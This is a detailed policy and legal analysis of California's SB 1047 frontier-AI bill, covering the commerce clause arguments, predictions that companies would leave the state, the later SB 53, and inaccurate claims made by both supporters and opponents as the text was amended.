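Andreessen Horowitz relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that the boxes would show where the fruit came from. The grower had been packing them 31 miles away in Blythe, California, and a new packing plant would have cost it about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled against Arizona and set a general test, under which a law that treats everyone alike and affects interstate commerce only incidentally is valid unless its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive"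 compared with its local benefits. The firm described the test as whether the burden exceeds the benefits, and leaving out "clearly" makes it sound much easier to strike a law down.

The firm's other authority was *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's Proposition 12 bans the sale in the state of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Californians get nearly all their pork from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because its main practical effects fall outside the state. Six thought that courts could still apply the balancing test, weighing burdens against benefits, in a case like this, and Andreessen Horowitz cited that majority. But the producers lost by five votes to four, which the firm's letter did not mention.

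The pork case would have helped the state defend SB 1047 as applied to models offered in California. If the state can refuse pork because of how an Iowa farmer housed a sow, it can plausibly refuse a model because of how a Texas company tested it. The bill also treated in-state and out-of-state companies alike, and California, unlike Arizona, would not have required anyone to do work in the state.

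The firm called the benefits to California "essentially nil" because federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Those laws punish attackers, while SB 1047 was meant to make developers take precautions before an attack, and judges usually hesitate to call a safety purpose worthless. The size of the benefit was uncertain, but a challenger would have had to show that the burden clearly outweighed it.

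Andreessen Horowitz had a much better case against the bill's literal text. Proposition 12 regulates sales in California, while SB 1047 would have regulated the training of a model and its release anywhere. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law on corporate takeovers that could have blocked deals between people who had no connection with Illinois. A California law governing a Texas company's model with no Californian users would have had a similar defect. But courts prefer readings that keep a law constitutional, so a judge would probably have limited the bill's reach instead of striking it down.

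If the bill did not apply to developers outside California, as the firm argued, it could hardly have placed a tremendous burden on them. Lawyers can make both arguments and let the court choose, but success on the argument about reach would weaken the one about commerce.

### What a court would have had to decide

A judge would have had to decide which kinds of contact with California were enough for the bill to apply to a company. Suppose four companies each train a model above the bill's thresholds, all on chips in Texas. The last column of the table is a prediction.

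| Company | Literal text | Wiener's "doing business" rule | Probable result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices in San Francisco, sells the model nationwide | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Offices in Austin, sells the model nationwide | Covered | Covered | Covered for the release in California; duties before training in dispute |
| Offices in Austin, sells other software in California but withholds the model there | Covered | Covered | Doubtful |
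| Offices in Austin, no customers or staff in California | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The dispute in the second row arises because some duties applied before release and others before training. A court could easily connect the duties before release to a release in California. But the Austin company would have written its safety protocol, or failed to, in Texas, perhaps a year before it had a customer in California. The state could have argued that the duties before training were conditions for selling in California, like Proposition 12's rules on the size of a sow's pen. Unlike those rules, however, these duties were not written as conditions of sale.

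Even the first row is uncertain, because a lab's engineers may work in one state while its chips run in another. xAI, for instance, had its offices in the Bay Area and its main cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. Judges would have had to decide whether training happens where the people are or where the machines are. If they had chosen the machines, a San Francisco company could have claimed, without moving any employees, that the bill's pre-training duties did not apply to it.

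### What a move would have gained

Wiener argued that moving a headquarters would not have exempted a company from the bill unless it also stopped doing business in California. He called the idea of companies fleeing a "tired argument" for this reason when Fortune (2024) reported OpenAI's opposition in August.

A company with a popular product would probably have lost more by leaving California than by complying with the bill. Californians are about 12 percent of the US population, so a developer earning $3 billion a year from American customers, spread evenly, would have given up about $360 million a year by leaving. The largest penalty for a first violation on a $100 million training run would have been $10 million, and a company that complied would have paid none. Compliance would also have had costs, including audits, staff and possibly delayed releases, but these would have had to be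 very large to make leaving worthwhile.

The same reasoning is weaker for a company without customers to lose. Andreessen Horowitz noted that the bill applied to developers who never sold their model. Under the final text, such a developer had duties that started before training. But a lab that wanted a model only for its own research could have trained and used it in Nevada, and the presumption about state borders would probably have protected it.

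Wiener's answer also leaves out decisions that do not depend on the law's exact reach. A founder choosing between San Francisco and Austin might take the bill as a sign of what the Legislature would do next, even if the bill would apply to the company in either city. Andreessen Horowitz made roughly this argument when it called the bill "another government decision that pushes tech companies out". Because the argument is about reputation, the bill's definitions could not have disproved it.

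### OpenAI's letter and the other warnings

OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August, two days after the Assembly published a much softened version. OpenAI (2024) mainly argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models, because dangers such as biological weapons are matters of national security. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, also wrote that the bill would slow innovation and lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state in search of greater opportunity".

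This prediction was about people, and Kwon offered no survey, figure or example to support it. He did not say that OpenAI itself would move. On companies, he quoted with approval Lofgren's warning, in her letter of 7 August, of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

Incorporating outside California would have changed nothing, since the bill applied regardless of where a company was incorporated, and many large Californian companies are Delaware corporations anyway. Withholding a model from Californians might have let a company that trained it elsewhere avoid the bill, as in the table's third row, but not on Wiener's reading.

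Wiener answered OpenAI the same day. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, he said that leaving California would make no sense because the bill would still apply to any company doing business there. His reply addressed Lofgren's point about companies better than Kwon's point about engineers, who might move to where the jobs are regardless of which laws their employer must obey.

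Bloomberg's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reported the closest any company came to acting on the threat to leave. According to one person familiar with OpenAI's property plans, the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about regulation in California. If the report was accurate, the bill was already affecting a business decision. But the source was anonymous, pausing talks is far short of leaving, and the report appeared in a week when OpenAI was lobbying against the bill and had reason to let such a story out.

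NVCA (2024), the trade association for American venture capital firms, warned that "even a slight migration" of AI startups could hurt California's tax revenue, given the state's budget deficit and its dependence on capital gains taxes. California does depend on these taxes, and in a good year a few very successful share sales can supply a noticeable part of its revenue. But NVCA assumed a migration without showing that the bill would cause one, and nearly all startups were too small to be covered. California also taxes its residents on their gains wherever the company is, so the revenue at risk depended on where founders, employees and investors lived.

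### Jobs, earlier moves and products withheld in Europe

Of these opponents, only Andreessen Horowitz offered much data. Citing the industry association CompTIA, it wrote that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose both lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023.

These figures are evidence against Wiener's remark that San Francisco had come "roaring back", at least for technology as a whole, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of SB 1047. Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, so it cannot have caused losses in 2023, when large technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. The figures also cover all technology jobs, and the AI companies were growing while others shrank.

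The firm named Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters or built major new facilities elsewhere. Apple's North Carolina campus was an addition, and its headquarters stayed in Cupertino. The article it cited for HP was about Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a separate company, which said it was moving to Houston for lower costs and recruitment. Tesla did move its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021, but it opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023. Companies do leave California, but a company that moves its headquarters doesn't necessarily move its engineers.

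The firm's more relevant evidence was its statement that Apple and Meta had announced they would not make AI models available in Europe because of EU regulation. Lofgren also used the Meta example. The example shows that large companies will sometimes keep a product out of a rich market of 450 million people when they dislike the rules, which is a fair reply to the argument that California is too big a market to leave.

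The European example fits SB 1047 less well in other respects. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and the article that Andreessen Horowitz cited said only that Apple might delay the features. Most of them reached European iPhones in spring 2025. Meta complained of an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its dispute with European regulators was mainly over the use of personal data for training. Its restriction lasted longer, and the April 2025 licence for Llama 4 still denied Europeans the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Neither company was reacting to a duty to test for catastrophic risks, and neither stopped doing business in Europe.

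### The privacy-law comparison

Wiener's main evidence that companies would not leave was California's record. He wrote to Lofgren that people had predicted an exodus whenever the state regulated to protect the public, including when it passed its privacy law, and that these predictions had "consistently proven false". The privacy law took effect in 2020, and California remained the centre of the American technology industry.

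The comparison with California's privacy law is good evidence against the most dramatic predictions, because it shows that the industry can absorb a strict state law that it fought hard. It does not show that nobody left, or that the industry would not have grown faster without the law. It also depends on whether SB 1047 would have reached companies outside California. A company in Ohio with enough Californian customers has to obey the privacy law, so moving there does not exempt a company from it. If a court had held that much of SB 1047 applied only to training inside California, companies would have had a stronger incentive to move than they had under the privacy law.

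Unlike SB 1047, the privacy law also spread its costs over many thousands of businesses, most of which could not have considered moving because of it. SB 1047 would have affected a handful of very rich developers, and could have stopped one of them from releasing its most valuable product. If even two or three had left, California would have lost a large part of the frontier industry.

### California after SB 53

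California did pass a law on frontier AI, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

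The leading developers are still concentrated in California. Of the five that Epoch AI ranked largest by computing power in September 2026, four are headquartered in the Bay Area or have a parent company that is: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The fifth, SpaceXAI, belongs to SpaceX, which left California for Texas. When Elon Musk announced the move in July 2024, he called a new state law on schools and pupils' gender identity the final straw. The following month he publicly supported SB 1047.

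Counts of top AI companies in California are weak evidence of whether companies would leave. In April 2024, Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) put 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state. Newsom gave the number as 32 in his veto message that September and again when he signed SB 53 a year later. Neither the drop from 35 nor the steady 32 shows whether companies moved, because rankings like this also change as companies rise, fail and merge. All three figures also date from before SB 53 was in force.

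Hiring data have the same problem with dates. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that California had 15.7 percent of American job advertisements for AI skills in 2024, compared with 8.8 percent for Texas. SB 1047 was introduced, debated and vetoed that year, so employers did not desert the state while the bill was pending. But an employer with an urgent vacancy would not necessarily have stopped hiring because of a bill that might be vetoed.

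Experience under SB 53 only partly tests the prediction that companies would leave California over SB 1047, mainly because SB 53 requires less. It does not ban the release of a dangerous model or require a shutdown capability or yearly audits, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Anthropic, which had asked for major changes to SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Companies that accept SB 53 might still have left over SB 1047.

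By December 2026, SB 53 had also been in force for only eleven months, and a large company takes years to move because it has office leases and staff with children in school. When revenue and investment multiply within a year or two, as in the AI boom, developers expand almost everywhere, so it would be very hard to see in the totals whether a law had made California slightly less attractive.

The alternatives to California have changed since 2024, when it would have been the only state with a frontier AI safety law. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists New York and Illinois alongside California as the states with the strongest such laws, so a developer that moved to either would still face state rules. President Trump has also issued an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI, which gives a company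 that dislikes SB 53 a reason to stay and wait for the federal government to override it. SB 1047's opponents were predicting what companies would do if one state acted alone and nobody expected federal intervention, and that prediction has not yet been tested.

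## Supporters' own inaccurate or overstated claims

SB 1047's supporters also made inaccurate claims about the bill, usually by describing it as milder than its text. Most of the important errors are in Senator Wiener's two open letters, of 20 May and 1 July 2024. Several later amendments brought the bill closer to his description.

### When the state could sue

On 1 July Wiener told Y Combinator and a16z that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer of a covered model failed to test it or to reduce catastrophic risk, and "if a catastrophe then occurs". But the bill's text at the time, dated 20 June, let the Attorney General sue anyone "violating this chapter" and did not require harm for penalties. The California Legislature struck out that enforcement clause on 3 July, and that day's redline shows the old wording.

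Wiener's claim was therefore false under the bill's text. It remained false after the 3 July rewrite, because the new penalty clause did not require harm either.

The error mattered because Wiener was comparing the bill with existing law. He argued that the bill's liability was "profoundly smaller" than what developers already faced, since any injured person could already sue over any model. But an ordinary negligence suit requires an injury, and his summary left out the part of the bill with no counterpart in negligence law, the penalty for skipping precautions. Anthropic's request later that month to narrow pre-harm enforcement would have made little sense if Wiener's description had been right.

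Wiener's May letter had been closer to the bill's text. He listed damages after a catastrophe, civil penalties and orders to stop a release as separate remedies. But he was imprecise in calling the penalties "extremely modest except in the case of repeated, flagrant, malicious behavior". The text in print that day set the higher cap for "any subsequent violation", with or without malice. Even a first violation could have brought an eight-figure penalty, which a company might not have considered modest.

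When the Assembly narrowed the penalties in August, Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that developers "can now face civil penalties only for violations that actually cause harm" or an imminent threat. By using the word "now," he acknowledged that the earlier text had allowed broader penalties. The copy of Wiener's July letter on the campaign's website has no correction.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who defended the bill, overstated the August concession. In the short version of his guide to the amended bill, he wrote that the Attorney General could fine a developer whose violation "causes or materially enables critical harms", and that otherwise there was "only injunctive relief". The clause's final wording set a much lower bar. For example, if thieves stole a model's weights and used the model to empty one family's bank account, the developer could owe a penalty if the Attorney General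 showed that missing the 72-hour deadline for reporting the theft had caused the loss. That loss would be far too small to count as a critical harm.

Mowshowitz's summary contradicted the bill's text, but he had warned that the short version was "a bit lossy", and his long version quotes the clause in full. He also asked readers to point out any struck-out words he had copied by mistake. However, his commentary just above the quoted clause described serious fines as coming only "after large harms have taken place". He overstated how much the amendment weakened safety.

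Brookings went further in its 27 September article on misrepresentations of the bill, which was written to help the governor decide. It stated that the Attorney General could now sue only "once critical harm is imminent or has already occurred". Under the bill's enrolled text, the Attorney General could seek an injunction over any violation, and penalties did not depend on critical harm either. The statement was therefore false, and it made the bill look weaker than it was.

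The same article described the Board of Frontier Models as responsible for updating the thresholds and issuing guidance. The bill assigned that work to the Government Operations Agency, subject to the Board's approval. Brookings later added an editor's note about the veto but corrected neither statement.

Calvin described the penalty clause correctly but was too reassuring about injunctions. He wrote that the bar was high because existing California law allows them only for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Governments often face a lower bar. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county sought a preliminary injunction under an ordinance that specifically provided for injunctions. The California Supreme Court held that if the government shows it will probably win such a case, judges should presume that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.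 The defendant can rebut that presumption, and a judge might have hesitated to halt a product worth billions, but the Attorney General would have started from a stronger position than Calvin suggested.

### Copies outside the developer's control

In the July letter, Wiener also wrote that "the bill has never required the original developer to retain shutdown capabilities" over derivatives no longer in its control, though he qualified this with "we believe". He had been firmer in May, writing that the shutdown duty applied only to models held by "the original non-derivative developers" and that his team had deliberately drafted it that way.

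The bill's text on 20 May contained no such limit. Wiener had described something close to the wording that the California Legislature adopted sixteen days later, on 5 June.

The May statement is best treated as a credible account of what he intended, because it relied on one reading of an unclear phrase in the text, and the literal reading contradicted it. The "never" in July had the same weakness.

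He went on to write that recent amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. His reading of the 20 June definition was the better one, but the text stayed ambiguous until the Assembly amended it in August.

Wiener insisted that the bill had always been right about shutdown. This mattered more than most of the supporters' inaccurate claims, because the shutdown duty was central to the argument about open models. He implied that critics had misread the bill in the spring, but many of them had read the words as printed. He could accurately have said that the drafting was ambiguous and that the June amendments fixed it for most downloaded copies.

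### The $100 million figure and the startups

In the May letter, Wiener described covered models as the largest and most cost-intensive ones, "today costing over $100 million dollars". The bill had no minimum cost until 5 June, but the word "today" makes the figure a sound estimate of what such models cost rather than a legal threshold. He gave the actual test in brackets as models trained on 10^26 FLOP "or those with similar capabilities".

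A price in May 2024 did not address critics' worries about later years. Wiener partly accepted this in the same letter, acknowledging good-faith concerns that the wording could burden smaller developers and saying he was considering changes to the definition of a covered model. His statement was imprecise, and the June amendment made the figure a rule. Until then, anyone who mistook the price for a rule would have thought that the critics had invented the problem.

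After the bill gained a $100 million cost floor, Wiener overstated how far it exempted startups. In May he had written that the "vast majority" of AI startups would avoid the bill's requirements. In July he wrote that startups "aren't covered by the bill" because it covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. This ignored the fine-tuning test, which then had no minimum cost. Wiener knew about the test, because earlier in the same letter he wrote that a developer had to spend $100 million "or use massive amounts of compute significantly finetuning a model" to have any obligations.

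The California Legislature's privacy committee made the same mistake in its June analysis. It said the requirements "only impact models that cost over $100 million" to train, but the draft of the bill attached to the analysis included the fine-tuning test with no minimum cost.

No version of the bill exempted a company for being a startup. One of the letter's two recipients, a16z, had joined a $6 billion funding round in May for xAI, a young company whose Grok-3 later crossed the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The privacy committee also assumed that some startups could be covered when it denied that the bill would create "exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models". Brookings more carefully called the exempt companies "small startups".

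The claim that no startup could be covered was false under the bill's text, although nearly all startups probably would not have been covered. It did little to mislead the typical Y Combinator founder, whose company would never have come near the threshold. But the claim was easy for a16z to criticize in its August letter.

Mowshowitz also wrote, incorrectly, that the Government Operations Agency could raise the FLOP thresholds from 2027 but "cannot lower them". The final text let the agency raise or lower them. He was relying on a forecast that by 2027, 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million and 3 × 10^25 FLOP less than $10 million. In that case, the dollar floors would decide who was covered, and lowering the FLOP thresholds would not bring anyone new under the bill.

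That is a prediction about prices, and a bold one for fine-tuning, because the price of a chip-hour would have had to fall by about three-quarters from the earlier worked example. Mowshowitz said he only "presumed" the fine-tuning price would fall that far, but he stated the conclusion as a limit on the agency's power.

### The Frontier Model Division

Calvin's overview of the August amendments listed the "Elimination of the Frontier Model Division" among the changes. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) used the same heading on 19 August and reported that the proposed regulatory body had been eliminated. In the newsletter From the New World, the writer called Calvin's heading "clearly misleading" and argued that the Legislature had simply renamed the Division the Board of Frontier Models.

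The renaming claim was false on the text, because the 3 July version already had both bodies.

The critic could have made a better argument. Under the July text, the Division would have been part of the Government Operations Agency. The August amendments gave the Division's three most important jobs to that agency, under the same Board. Calvin correctly described the agency as "already existing", but the work had moved only from an office within the agency to the agency as a whole. Officials there might well have created a small unit to do it.

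But much of the Division's work did end, including its yearly review of developers' filings, so "eliminated in name only" was a larger exaggeration than Calvin's heading. The heading was accurate about the office but imprecise about its functions, and Calvin listed the surviving functions in the paragraph beneath it. Campus Technology's wording was also imprecise, since the Board was itself a proposed new regulatory body and had just grown.

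### Bans, testing and what the labs had promised

Wiener wrote in the "bottom line" of his May letter that the bill "doesn't ban training or deployment of any models". But the version then in print conditionally banned both, because it barred a developer without an exemption from training or releasing a covered model while an unreasonable risk remained. Wiener was right that the bill did not prohibit any model outright, and in July he made the narrower, accurate claim that it did not ban models "above a certain size".

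He also wrote in May that a developer whose tests showed no signs of extremely hazardous capabilities would be "in the clear". This was false, because under the bill's "reasonably exclude" standard at the time, a test that found nothing was not enough by itself. The error mattered because the weakness of existing tests was one of the opponents' best arguments.

Wiener also argued that the bill's testing rules would require nothing new of the large labs. In May he wrote that the testing they were already doing "would substantially meet" the bill's requirements, and in July that they had "already publicly committed" to testing. The privacy committee similarly described the risk assessments as broadly in line with procedures that developers "already claim to implement".

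The July letter cited the voluntary commitments that the White House announced in July 2023 with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Wiener did not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and which matched the bill more closely. The table compares both sets of commitments with the main duties in the 20 June text.

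| Duty in the bill on 1 July | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for catastrophic misuse before release | Promised | Promised |
| Protect model weights from theft | Promised for unreleased weights | Promised for unreleased weights |
| Write a safety plan and follow it | Not promised | Promised, with publication due by early 2025 |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Not promised | Promised, using each company's own risk thresholds |
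| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Not promised | Not promised |
| Report incidents to the state within 72 hours | Only a general promise to share information | Only a general promise to share information |
| Certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury | Not promised | Not promised |
| Obtain an outside auditor's certificate before release, from 2028 | Not promised | Not promised |

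The labs had not promised everything in the bill, and Wiener did not quite say they had. He wrote that the bill would turn "these and other important safety requirements" into law. His claim about testing broadly matched what the companies had promised, though xAI had not joined the White House commitments.

The May claim that current testing would "substantially meet" the bill's requirements had less support. No lab had yet tested a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the bill's standard at the time was the strictest it ever had. The claim was a prediction, and Wiener offered no lab's test results for it.

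Wiener argued that the labs had no reason to leave California over safety testing, "something they've already committed to do". This addressed the cost of running tests but not the legal risk. A company could willingly promise to test its models and still object to a law under which a court could find its tests inadequate and impose a penalty of 10 percent of its training cost. Wiener's own case for the bill depended on this difference between a promise and a legal duty. He argued that safety testing should be required by law because voluntary commitments might shift as companies changed leaders and faced new competitors.

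## Claims about text that had already been changed, and how claims spread

Some inaccurate claims about SB 1047 were accurate when first made. A critic correctly described the bill as it then stood, the Legislature changed the wording, and later writers repeated the old description without checking the new text.

The clearest case concerns the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance companies follow voluntarily. On 15 August 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, a step that Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called a rare move into state politics. They wrote that the bill "requires firms to adhere to voluntary guidance" from NIST that did not yet exist. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the sentence in an investigation he co-wrote for the AI policy newsletter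 Transformer (Lovely, in *Lies and deception*).

### When "implement" became "consider"

The members' claim would have been right in early June. The bill's 5 June text required a developer without an exemption to "implement all covered guidance" before training. That guidance included NIST's recommendations and industry best practices, so the bill would have made voluntary advice legally binding.

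The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed that duty in June. Its marked-up draft for the 18 June hearing strikes out the line about implementing guidance and adds that a developer "shall consider applicable guidance" from the Division, NIST and other reputable standard-setting bodies. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript, and the Legislature published the new wording on 20 June. The final text kept "shall consider" and added the US AI Safety Institute to the list.

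By 15 August, the members' claim had been out of date for eight weeks, for reasons unrelated to the August amendments. The California Legislature's current version had been in print for six weeks, since 3 July, so the members had plenty of time to check it.

The sentence came from a letter that Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, sent Wiener on 7 August. The committee's Democrats published the letter. Lofgren wrote that firms would have to follow voluntary guidance from industry and NIST. Her mention of industry matches the June definition of covered guidance, so she or her staff may have worked from the older text, though the letter doesn't confirm this.

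The word "consider" still had some force, which is the best defence of Lofgren's sentence. If a company had ignored a NIST recommendation and a disaster had followed, it would have struggled to persuade a court that it had taken proper care. Many companies would probably have followed the guidance to be safe, but Lofgren's claim was about what the bill required them to do.

### Two replies, and an error in one of them

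Wiener replied to Lofgren on 11 August. He conceded that NIST had not issued final guidance on the most relevant subject, the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, but pointed to a detailed draft from July. He did not give the simpler answer that the bill no longer required anyone to follow such guidance. Four days later, the eight members wrote to Newsom and repeated Lofgren's sentence without its reference to industry.

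The following week, Sunny Gandhi made a simpler point in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi, who worked for Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, called the claim "incorrect on two counts" because the bill did not require adherence and NIST had released guidance in July.

He was right about the requirement, but he was right that guidance existed only in a broad sense. The July document that best fits his description is the one Wiener had called a draft. NIST had also finished a risk profile for generative AI that month, and its general framework for managing AI risk dated from 2023. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) themselves listed that framework as a milestone in their 19 August letter to the Speaker of the Assembly.

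Lofgren made a better point about testing when she wrote that no standardised evaluations let a developer confirm with confidence whether a system could cause a critical harm. This was true, and Gandhi did not dispute it, but he argued against waiting for perfect information about a risk before reducing it.

Gandhi also made the opposite mistake when he judged the members' letter against wording published after they wrote it. He cited the "reasonable care" standard and the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, but the Assembly published both only after 15 August, and the bill still required reasonable assurance on the day of the letter. To rebut those points fairly, he should have said that the bill had just changed.

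Lofgren and Eshoo handled the August changes better than most opponents did. In their letter to the Speaker, they acknowledged that the Assembly had amended the bill "substantially" since they wrote to the governor, and praised the new public reporting rules. They still opposed the bill, arguing that the science of testing was too undeveloped to support it. They dropped the sentence about NIST without telling the Speaker that it had been wrong.

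The amendments did not make every criticism out of date. In a joint letter that month, NetChoice and its allies accepted that supporters had adopted amendments in good faith, but objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, which was true of every version.

Other opponents hardly changed their claims. On 6 September, after the last amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce still accused the bill of "demanding unrealistic guarantees" and imposing liability "regardless of culpability" in its *Request for Veto* (2024). Both claims were false according to the final text, which required reasonable care and made a developer liable only if it had breached one of its own duties.

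### The Division after its removal, and the "fast tracked" bill

Criticism of the Frontier Model Division became only partly outdated in August, when the Assembly abolished the office but kept some of its work. By September, objections to the Division's fees were out of date, since no other body had inherited the power to charge them. Objections to officials resetting the FLOP thresholds still applied, because the Government Operations Agency had taken over that job.

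The confusion has outlasted the bill. The article on the act in Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of Wikipedia's article from March 2026, says the Government Operations Agency would have reviewed the results of safety tests and incidents, but amendments had removed that task along with the Division.

In the spring, some opponents also said that the Legislature was "fast tracking" the bill, but the bill's history contradicts this. The Senate took fifteen weeks to pass the bill and amended it five times, and the Assembly voted on 28 August, three days before its deadline. The bill probably seemed fast to people in the AI industry who first heard of it in April or May.

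Lofgren repeated a milder version in August, writing that she had not expected the bill "to move quickly". Wiener called this puzzling, replying that he had published an outline in September 2023 and that the bill had since passed four policy committees, a fiscal committee and a floor vote.

### From investors' letters to Pelosi's statement

Investors who opposed the bill made their case directly to startup founders. On 1 July, Wiener objected to the letters, podcasts, social media posts and website that Y Combinator and a16z had produced. Fortune reported that month that one of a16z's open letters had predicted a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small business.

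In August, better-known people with no obvious stake in the outcome made similar arguments. Li published her essay, which included her disputed reading of the shutdown clause, on 6 August. The next day, Lofgren wrote that no entrepreneur would want to build on an AI system "if the developer could pull the plug at any time." Lofgren's argument is very close to Li's, but her footnotes cite an academic paper, a federal report, a Google Research blog post and a news story, not Li or a16z. The similarity alone does not show whether one borrowed from the other.

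Two days later, business groups were repeating the claims. CalChamber reported Li's and Lofgren's objections in one article. The L.A. Area Chamber (2024) shortened Lofgren's sentence and introduced an error. Its president, Maria Salinas, said that firms would have to follow both industry guidance and NIST itself, "which does not yet exist", although NIST dates from 1901.

*Silicon Valley Reps*, published on the local San Jose site Opportunity Now, presented Lofgren's mistaken claim as fact by saying she had "pointed out" that companies would have to comply with guidelines nobody had developed.

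Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill on 16 August. She called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*. To support this, she mostly referred readers to Lofgren's letter, the eight members' letter and Li's essay. Lofgren had also signed the members' letter, so two of the three sources came at least partly from her.

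Others then cited Pelosi and the other House members. Lovely reports that OpenAI did so in its letter of 21 August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter and a statement by Representative Ro Khanna in the footnotes of its letter to Newsom. From the New World listed Pelosi, the House Science Committee Democrats, Li, Ng, Y Combinator and a16z as proof of opposition "from all corners of America".

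The claim that firms had to follow NIST's guidance rested on Lofgren's letter, so the number of people who later cited it made its independent support look broader than it was. The critics were independent on many other questions, and Ng had his own long-standing objections to regulating models.

In late August, after the Assembly had rewritten much of the bill, Pelosi repeated the phrase "ill-informed" on the radio, KQED reported. She also denied a Politico story that she opposed the bill because Wiener might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress.

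Newsom vetoed the bill at the urging of critics including Google, Mozilla and the eight members of Congress, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). His veto message did not repeat the claims about NIST, prison or the kill switch. He mainly objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how and where people used them.

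### What the Transformer investigation documents

Lovely and his co-author argue that a16z started many of the misleading claims, and that others then "laundered" them until the public took them as fact. Their article compares the firm's statements with the bill and traces who later cited whom. It also reports that a16z had invested in Li's new $1 billion AI company, and that Li did not disclose this in her essay.

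Its strongest evidence is a quote from a16z, which claimed that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any hazardous capability. This was false, because the bill's text at the time required only reasonable assurance.

Some of the article's other claims are weaker. It calls the firm's argument about the shutdown clause a falsehood, citing Wiener's statement that the bill had "never" required control over other people's copies. But the spring text could fairly be read as requiring that, as critics said, and Wiener's "never" was an overstatement. The article also says the bill "only ever asked for 'reasonable assurance'", although the exemption used the stricter "reasonably exclude" until 5 June.

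It also doesn't link the claim about NIST to a16z. The closest industry claim came from Rob Sherman of Meta, who told lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist", according to a summer note by the European Audiovisual Observatory. Sherman's wording was easier to defend than Lofgren's, since the bill did depend on tests that nobody had standardised.

The accusation of lying is harder to support, because a lie requires the speaker to know the statement is false. The article infers that knowledge partly from an earlier episode. In November 2023, a16z told President Biden that researchers had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes whose inner workings people cannot explain. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later retracted the claim but left it pinned to the top of his social media page. That suggests carelessness about corrections, but it is not evidence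 of what anyone at the firm believed about SB 1047.

Neither a16z nor Casado answered the article's request for comment. The firm had already rejected a similar charge in its 2 August letter to Wiener, writing that it disagreed with his description of it as a fearmonger and was raising substantive concerns. Some of the letter's claims were false, but the firm also correctly identified a flaw in the shutdown definition, which the Assembly then fixed. Because the firm knew the text that well, it had less excuse for leaving its June statements uncorrected.

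Gandhi wrote, more cautiously, that the members' inaccuracies echoed industry talking points, whether "intentional or unintentional". Lofgren and Eshoo attributed their views to the committee's expert staff, who they said were in constant contact with academics, companies, open-source developers and venture capitalists. That contact could explain how an industry argument reached a congressional letter without anyone lying.

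### Polls that described two different bills

Both sides also commissioned opinion polls. Gandhi told the members that 77 percent of likely California voters supported SB 1047. The figure matches a poll by David Binder Research for the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund co-sponsored the bill. The pollsters asked about a proposal to make companies test AI models for safety risks. People who support that proposal may not support a bill with audits, penalties and a shutdown duty.

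The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that favours regulation, polled Californians in early August, and the California Chamber of Commerce ran its own poll. Both groups named the bill and then described it.

| Commissioned by | How the question described the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | Companies that develop advanced AI must run safety tests, and are liable if a model causes catastrophic harm and they did not take appropriate precautions | 65% | 25% |
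| California Chamber of Commerce | A new state agency would determine how companies can develop AI models; small startups could pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out officials' orders; some say companies would leave the state | 28% | 46% |

Most people had probably heard little or nothing about the bill, so they were mainly judging the description in front of them.

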